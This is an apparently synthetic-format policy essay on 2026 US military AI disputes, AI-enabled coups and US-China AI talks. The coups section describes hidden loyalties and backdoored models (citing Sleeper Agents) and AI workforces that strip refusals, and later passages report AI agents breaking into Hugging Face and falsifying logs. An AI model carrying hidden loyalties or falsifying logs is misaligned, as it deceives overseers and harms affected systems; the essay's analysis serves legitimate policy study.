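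OpenAI published principles in July that exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons from its Pentagon contracts (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for requesting. The difference may be who interprets the limits, since OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions and "not make them alone". In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon "safety theater".

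A company also needs other customers before it can afford to refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A firm that sold mainly to the military would probably have had to give in.

The courts protected Anthropic's other business but did not limit what the armed forces may do with AI. Neither court had to decide whether a particular kind of surveillance or weapon was legal, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it wanted. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains vital technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

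Congress could settle the matter, because a statute on autonomous weapons or bulk surveillance would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. It would also satisfy both sides' stated principles, because elected representatives would decide and the law would catch up with the technology. So far Congress has done little. Hegseth notified the relevant committees of the designation, as the law requires, but did not describe in his letters what milder measures he had considered. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents, which might help Congress learn about failures but would not forbid any use. OpenAI says it, too, wants legislation on the riskiest military uses.

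Military lawyers become more important under an "any lawful use" clause, because they advise commanders on what is lawful. The record of this dispute shows no role for them, and Hegseth's strategy does not mention them. He dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Their successors may give the same advice, but lawyers whose superiors can remove them are a poor substitute for a law or an independent supplier.

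Employees of AI companies had some influence on the argument but no visible influence on the outcome. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, while their employers continued to supply the Pentagon. Former service secretaries and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic. Objections from people inside a supplier now carry a risk for the company. One reason given in Michael's memo was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to raise such questions.

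### Competition as an argument for fewer limits

Hegseth's strategy gives competition as the main reason for removing limits, citing an "AI arms race" and unnamed adversaries, most obviously China. Trump's June memorandum was likewise part of a broader effort to keep the American lead over China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. But in the posts of 27 February that started the ban, Trump and Hegseth wrote about presidential authority, soldiers' lives and a company they considered arrogant, and didn't mention China.

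The ban is also hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. Hegseth had ordered that troops get the best models within 30 days, then spent more than six months removing the only one on the classified cloud. He may have thought a temporary loss was worth it to stop other suppliers from setting conditions. Even so, his choice suggests that he cared more about controlling suppliers than about keeping the strongest available model.

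Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former security officials cite the competition with China in support of Anthropic. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports their claim that Anthropic's position strengthens the American edge in AI. The claim has some merit, because a company that fears being treated as a saboteur may decide not to work with the military. A race with China increases the risk of waiting for AI to improve, but it doesn't make unreliable AI more reliable. Hegseth offered no estimate of the risk of waiting or of the risks he was accepting.

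### What other states can expect

Foreigners had little protection even under Anthropic's terms. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and Claude Gov could already help with foreign intelligence and cyberattacks. The condition on autonomous weapons would have mattered far more to people abroad, who are the most likely targets.

A strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli offensive, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and some American personnel's overreliance on Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and nothing shows that Claude was involved. People took part in selecting the targets,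 so this was not a fully autonomous weapon. Keeping a human in the process may therefore protect civilians much less than it seems to if that person trusts the machine too much.

An ally that buys American military AI or fights alongside American forces also has this problem. It can set rules for its own soldiers, but it has no vote in Congress, and it may share the blame for an American mistake. A rival has to plan for what American forces could do, since the Pentagon can change its own rules without telling outsiders. An American policy on autonomous weapons is therefore unlikely to reassure China much, and China can cite Hegseth's strategy to justify removing its own limits. Patell and Guest's proposals for reassuring rivals, such as training military models to respect other countries' sovereignty, would require the kind of built-in restriction that the appeals court treated as a supply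 chain risk.

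## How control of advanced AI could free a leader from domestic checks

Courts, Congress and a supplier that wouldn't back down all played some part in the dispute over Claude. An older check on rulers is that they need other people to drive tanks, make arrests and collect taxes, and any of those people can refuse.

On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and the commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. The 190 legislators who got in voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

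Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Once machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy without persuading anybody to help. They name three developments that would make this easier: AI workforces loyal to one person, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

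### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Governments have ordinary reasons to replace staff with AI. It may be cheaper and faster, and their rivals may be adopting it too. This becomes dangerous if all the systems take orders from one person. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten commanders, who each decide independently and have an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only about 11 per cent. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, each with the same 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is nearly 80 per cent, because copies given the same order tend to respond the same way.

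Officers don't decide entirely independently whether to obey orders. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh found that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, to avoid fighting each other. This means a few visible refusals can also spread through an army.

Hidden loyalties are a danger even if the AI appears to obey the proper authorities. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but secretly serve the developer. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a simple version of such hidden behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

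Exclusive access to the most advanced AI would give a few people the equivalent of an enormous staff of hackers, weapons designers and strategists, while anyone who might oppose them would have to rely on weaker systems. American developers already keep their best models to themselves for months. This hardly matters politically while those models are only somewhat better than the public ones, but it would matter far more if a few months' lead were worth years of progress.

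### A president's route and a company's

A president could begin to escape domestic checks legally. Competition with a foreign rival gives the government a reason to put AI into the armed forces and civilian agencies quickly. The president commands the armed forces, so the systems follow orders from the top, and officials remove built-in refusals because these cause delays. AI replaces people who object. The president also uses the best models to find legal pretexts, watch opponents and win over voters. Eventually the president ignores a court ruling or postpones an election, and nobody who disagrees controls enough force to stop this.

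The research institute LawAI supports the early part of this account. It describes five ways AI could enlarge presidential power under existing constitutional doctrine, none of which requires even AGI. Four would extend what a president can do through emergency powers, law enforcement, control of information and national security operations. The fifth would give the president tighter control over how officials use those powers. No president can personally supervise a government of several million people, but an AI system could check many of their decisions against the president's wishes. Much of what a president did to escape domestic checks might therefore be lawful, and an AI trained to obey the law might help with most of it.

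In a company, the chief executive would gradually replace researchers with AI systems, so that fewer people knew what went into each new model. At present those researchers have power over the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They supported him, but a staff that powerful could also have opposed him. A chief executive with an AI workforce could secretly make a model loyal to himself and sell it to the armed forces, whose testers would know less about it than he did. In a crisis, drones and communications networks running on the model would obey him instead of their commanders.

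As early as 2017, two of OpenAI's founders warned Elon Musk against a company structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

A president looks like a more immediate danger than an AI company. A president already has legal authority and an army, and mainly lacks staff who will never refuse orders, which AI could provide. A company starts with neither, and in June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models. Several American companies are also close in AI capability, so none has the lead that a coup would probably require.

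### Safeguards, and doubts about the danger

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against using AI to seize power, train their models to follow them, audit the models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Systems from different suppliers are less likely to make the same decisions. If an illegal order needed systems from three suppliers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying, it would succeed 51 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it needed only one.

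Audits can find a hidden goal, at least in today's models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. An auditor from Congress would probably have only the fourth team's level of access unless a law required more.

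Rules built into the model are politically harder to adopt, because a federal appeals court has allowed the Pentagon to treat the possibility of built-in refusals as a supply chain risk. Whoever holds the model's weights could also try to remove the rules by retraining it.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to monitor it. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but it would do little to deter one who was sure the AI was loyal.

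Other researchers doubt that AI will become so powerful, but Amadori and colleagues list extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation among the risks even under the replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will not let anyone prevail over everyone else. Davidson's concerns now extend well beyond coups. In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he warned that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation that moves at machine speed. A slow weakening of legislatures and courts is more plausible than a robot army around the White House, and it could affect other countries in many of the same ways.

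### Why a leader without checks is more dangerous abroad

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who had to consent to a war would hesitate, because they would have to fight and pay for it. Later research suggests that elections matter less than whether the leader answers to anybody. In "Strongmen and Straw Men" (2012), Jessica Weeks found that between 1946 and 1999, civilian dictatorships in which a party elite could remove the leader were no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts. Personal dictators and military juntas started them more often. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who becomes a dictator, but people who seized power with AI would tend to be similar.

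Fearon's account of war explains why accountability would matter. In the earlier example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both are overconfident, the first might put its chance of winning at 55 per cent, and the second might put its own at 60 per cent. Fighting is then worth 45 to the first and 50 to the second, or 95 in all, so they can still divide the 100 peacefully. But if the first state's leader feels only 1 of the 10 lost, because the people who bear the rest have no say, fighting is worth 54 to that leader. The two sides now want at least 104 between them, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

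Domestic checks have not kept the United States out of wars with weaker states. Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq in October 2002, for example. Voters turned against that war largely because of its toll, above all in American lives. Using machines as the occupying force would remove much of that toll, even for a president who still had to face the voters.

Rivals would also have less reason to trust an unchecked leader's promises. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, so fear of voters does little to guarantee such promises today. The loss of predictability would matter more. When many officials and legislators share in a decision, policy usually changes slowly, and outsiders can see it changing. If one person decides and AI carries out the orders, rivals have to guess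 what that person will want once domination is easy.

A company's power could alarm rival states too. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore treat an American chief executive's private AI workforce as a threat from Washington, even if Washington had lost control of it.

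Allies would also have less influence if AI drafted and carried out a leader's policies, because there would be far fewer people to lobby. In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argued that other democracies accepted American dominance after 1945 partly because American politics was so open that their governments could see decisions coming and lobby the people who made them. Britain lobbied successfully in October 2026, when it regained early access to American models for its safety testers.

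### Bounding power

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by the political scientist Andy Hall, describes constitutions as ways to deter abuses of power. Hall cites Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because consuls, senate and assemblies could each block the others. These checks failed within decades of Polybius's death, after soldiers had become loyal to the generals they depended on for land and plunder. When Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, nearly all his officers deserted him, but his soldiers followed.

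In *Bounding Power*, Daniel Deudney extends the constitutional argument to relations between states. He argues that security means avoiding both anarchy, in which nothing restrains violence between states, and hierarchy, in which one power rules the rest. According to Inoguchi's (2008) review, Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain each other. Some restraints are physical, such as an ocean or the lack of advanced weapons, and technology can remove them. People have to build the others. Deudney concludes that in the nuclear age political liberty cannot survive without new unions between states.

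AI hegemony would reduce anarchy by creating hierarchy, so by Deudney's standard it would not provide security even if it ended war between the great powers. Katzke and Futerman cite a January 2024 essay in which Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied the theory to superintelligence. They argue that superintelligence may be incompatible with republican government, because no limit on such great power seems credible. The best remaining possibility might be an enlightened despot, which the framers of the American constitution set out to prevent. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence could preserve democracy only if it put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably, and a race to superintelligence would leave less time to learn how.

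A coalition of allies probably could not restrain a leader whom American institutions had failed to restrain. Congress and the courts have legal authority over a president, and people inside the government may act on that authority. Allies have no such authority or people to act on it, and most of them rely on the United States for their defence. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, but that would work too slowly. A joint project like Belfield's might give them more influence, but only if they secured their share of the project before the leader stopped needing them.

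Inoguchi asks how the world could reach the global union Deudney proposes without much violence or a rigid hierarchy, both of which Deudney's theory is meant to avoid. A hegemon with superintelligence might be able to create such a union, but the other members would then have no way to restrain the hegemon.

### One project or several

Merging American AI development into a single project would make it easier to protect secrets and to pause for safety, but it would remove the organisations best able to catch abuse. Competing companies can examine each other's models, defend their customers against each other's systems and hire each other's whistleblowers. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have an AI good enough to check its models for hidden loyalties. Hadshar and Davidson argued in December 2024 against merging Western AGI development into one project, partly because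 of the power it would concentrate.

Secrecy makes this worse, because measures that hide AI work from Chinese spies can also hide it from Congress. Even Senator McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 law on atomic energy, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that frontier AI needs government security measures but fears they will give control of it to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Leicht would divide the resulting power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2026) similarly concluded from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that no institution should decide alone which safeguards apply.

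Spreading powerful AI more widely also has dangers. Ten commanders are safer than one because an order that needs all of them fails if any one refuses. But if many people hold a model that can help design a pathogen, it takes only one of them to do harm. If each of 100 holders had an independent 1 per cent chance of misusing the model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that a few private firms are writing the rules for AI without input from citizens, yet proposes a tiered system, not the same access for everyone.

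A government could require two institutions to approve any dangerous use of a model, or it could give each institution its own copy. Requiring joint approval doesn't create another place from which the model can leak. Separate copies protect better against a coup, since neither institution can shut the other out, but they give thieves more targets. Congress would also need chips and skilled staff to make much use of a copy. Wide access seems worth the risk for ordinary research and cyberdefence, but shared control of a few copies looks safer for weapons design. Shared control would fail, however, if everyone whose approval was required answered to the same president.

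Supporters of a centralised project can reply that all these checks would be worthless if China won. An American project would at least start in a democracy, whereas Xi Jinping already faces few checks. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, but only if the United States keeps its liberal and republican character. A secret national project would put that character at risk. The risk might be worth taking if China were close to winning with its own centralised project. But Beijing has not pooled its computing power in one, so a merger now would give up domestic checks to beat a rival project that may not exist.

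## The US-China talks on AI risk in 2026

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both hoped that an American lead would help bring China to an agreement. There is now some evidence about this, because Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. If a lead does help, China should have accepted something in those talks that it would otherwise have refused.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

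US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks never reached a second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the Geneva talks stalled, and they want future delegations to combine senior officials with technical experts.

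Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks on AI risk in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) gives a different motive, both governments' fear that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, in New York. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. At the Washington summit a few days later, the two leaders set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

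They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable.

### What each side put in writing

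The official American and Chinese texts from September match closely, apart from Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The accounts of the November meeting differ much more.

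| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Dialogue (September) | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | The same, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (November) | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
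| Joint guardrails (November) | Trump: agreed | No mention |

Xi's remark appears in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the official Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting. The report does not mention military decisions. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, no written statement from either side included the agreement Bessent described. The leaders could have put it in writing. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (Anews, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

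Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the same interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation the drone was part of. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about this difference, which was also one of the two points on which the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out.

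Neither version defines "involved". People took part in selecting the targets before the strike on the school in Minab, and their involvement did not prevent it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. Liao also said that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve some decisions for people. Outsiders could hardly check whether an officer had considered a recommendation or merely approved it.

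The 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House did publish it. The Shenzhen agreement covers much more, but a government that broke it could plausibly deny having promised anything.

### What was working by December

Senior US and Chinese officials meet to discuss AI risk and plan to meet again. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side has published anything that came of this.

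By early December the incident channel was still only a plan. Neither government had said publicly that it was open, who would answer it or what each side would have to report. In September, Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had defined "serious incident" or said what form a notification would take.

Experts have suggested several definitions of an incident that the two governments should report to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes that one government notify the other when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July,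 in which nearly 700 agents broke in and falsified logs to hide what they had done, would count under Triolo's definition but perhaps not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents, and wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

Staffing is just as unsettled. Bessent and He are economic officials, whereas the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's science ministry, planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry played supporting roles in that dialogue. Triolo thinks the channel needs its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Both countries would first have to make their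 companies report serious incidents, he adds, so that each government has the information to pass on.

The channel would be most useful if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also call it an accident, so the message would need evidence. That evidence would normally come from logs, but the Hugging Face agents had falsified such logs, so even an honest government might send false information. Triolo thinks the channel could keep working through periods of tension if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information, but a company or an intelligence agency would often want to withhold the details that would prove an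 accident.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend modelling an AI dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. They think the agreement shows that the two countries can keep such talks going if meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. The maritime talks also show how easily one side can walk away. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

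### Why the two governments talked

Bessent's explanation, that China is talking because it is behind, has little support in what China agreed to. The dialogue and the incident channel place the same duties on both sides and require very little of either. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, but China did not promise to stop such copying or to restrict its open-weight models. The incident channel was also an American proposal. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials announced it before Trump and Xi met in Washington.

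Chan gives a better version of the argument. He thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If he is right, the lead makes the United States more willing to negotiate, and Chinese weakness has little to do with it. But Trump drew the opposite conclusion in September, the day after the summit's results came out. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he claimed a lead of "at least a year" and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Estimates of the lead from Epoch AI and the government testers range from three to eight months.

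Others think the gap between the two countries matters most, and that it is small. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. His argument explains why the agreements were so limited better than why the countries reached any.

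Chinese state media and commentators reversed Bessent's account, saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). But Trump and Xi had already discussed a dialogue in May, so the July partnerships cannot be the original reason.

Shared fear fits the timing better, at least for the incident channel. In May, officials talked about criminals and terrorists. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had hacked into outside systems, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, the United States was proposing a way to report incidents. Trump's shift also fits this explanation. Before the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to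 Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Two months later, when technology outages were causing him political trouble at home, he wanted guardrails because the technology "may be too super". Published figures give no indication that the American lead changed much between the two statements.

China has its own reasons to fear AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and that an AI causing chaos across the country would threaten its rule. The Party probably thinks it can control Chinese developers and worries more about an American company rushing out a new model. If so, the American lead did help bring China to the talks, but by making an American company the most likely cause of a disaster, which is very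 different from the leverage Bessent had in mind.

China may also have agreed to discuss AI as a way to steady its wider relationship with the United States. Geopolitechs reports that China seemed to treat the earlier AI dialogue this way, much like past talks on climate. The 2026 summits also dealt with tariffs, coal and Taiwan, and China may have seen an AI dialogue as an easy way to help those discussions. This would help explain why Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the United States placed restrictions on Chinese companies renting chips abroad.

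Amodei's hope that a leader could bargain with its advantage remains untested. The United States saw no need to bargain, and never offered to trade any of its lead, for instance by relaxing chip controls in return for limits on dangerous models. The talks therefore don't prove that a lead is useless in negotiations.

### What a limit on AI development would require

Experts in both countries mostly want the official talks to stay limited in scope. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to keep export controls and open-source policy off the agenda and exchange technical advice on cybersecurity, weapons and reliability. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, quotes a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She prefers joint exercises, agreed terminology and a communication channel for incidents, partly because one country might mistake the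 other's malfunctioning AI for an attack.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much larger agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. People could still use existing models.

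The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because training methods improve each year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

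To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the AI chips are. They would trace sales from the few factories that make them, require owners to report their chips, watch for unusual electricity use, pay attention to whistleblowers, and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. Inspectors would need constant physical access until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the chips.

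The threshold is so low to ensure that a small hidden cluster would need a long time to train a banned model. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which a model needs approval, but about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it is banned. A hundred hidden clusters of this size, working together efficiently, would need only about a week to reach 10²⁴, so the treaty depends on inspectors finding most of them, or on training across many sites remaining difficult.

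Better algorithms could let developers get around the limits without extra chips. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. This ban is the weakest part of the treaty because research is harder to detect than chips. Thousands of chips use a lot of power and space, while a researcher with a new idea may need only a small computer. Enforcement would depend on laws, interviews and informants, in countries where informing on a state project can be very dangerous.

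Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes tools that could make inspections less intrusive. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has reason to be optimistic. The tools are meant to let an inspector confirm, for example, that certain chips are running an existing model rather than training a new one, without seeing the model's weights or customers' data. Amodo's pilot system records traffic in and out of a rack of Nvidia chips. An inspector can then repeat some of the declared work elsewhere and check that the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to cheat its monitoring and publishes the failures. Both projects are useful, but they cover only a few racks and cannot find undeclared data centres.

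The United States and China would run the treaty through a council, at first as its only members. Each could use its own intelligence services to check the other, so neither would have to trust an international agency as completely as the Baruch Plan required. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone would last a couple of years before someone else did. The council would therefore have to bring in almost every other country, offering access to AI to those that joined and possibly imposing sanctions on those that refused. To other countries, this would look much like dominance by two powers instead of one.

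Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo medicines and other benefits, inspectors might learn secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They thought the plan could technically work if governments adopted it in 2025, but that further progress might undermine it. They saw no political will for it.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Washington has given two reasons for not pausing AI development, and they don't fit together well. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, and reliable inspection could in principle solve it. Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading and meant to stay ahead. A Chinese promise to pause, however well inspected, would not remove that second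 reason, because it would only make the American lead more secure.

Beijing objects to any measure that could stop it from catching up. In early September, the state broadcaster, China Central Television, published two conditions for talks, quoted by the Center for American Progress. It said that negotiators should first separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also said that before asking China to restrict its models, the United States should show, with third-party audits, that American rules bind American companies.

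The second condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Illinois has passed a law that will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028, and several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first condition is much harder to meet, because a model that can break into a power grid is both a security threat and a sign of which country is ahead. A limit on such models would also hold back the country that had not yet built one. China could reasonably see that as an American attempt to stop the race when it suited the United States.

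A freeze would not affect the two countries equally. If all training above some level stopped tomorrow, American companies would still have the better models and most of the chips. If it stopped after China had caught up, the United States would have lost a lead it had spent years and a great deal of money to gain. MIRI's limits avoid part of this problem because they are so low that both countries would have to stop well short of what they can already do, but neither is likely to accept them for the same reason.

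### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to set rules without waiting for the two powers. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement may still help with incidents, because companies usually learn of an accident before any government does, but it gives Beijing no way to receive alerts from OpenAI.

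On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Such a framework could give a say to the countries that MIRI's two-member council would leave out. It would have little effect on the most capable models without American consent, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He described the guardrails he announced after Shenzhen as being between "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi.
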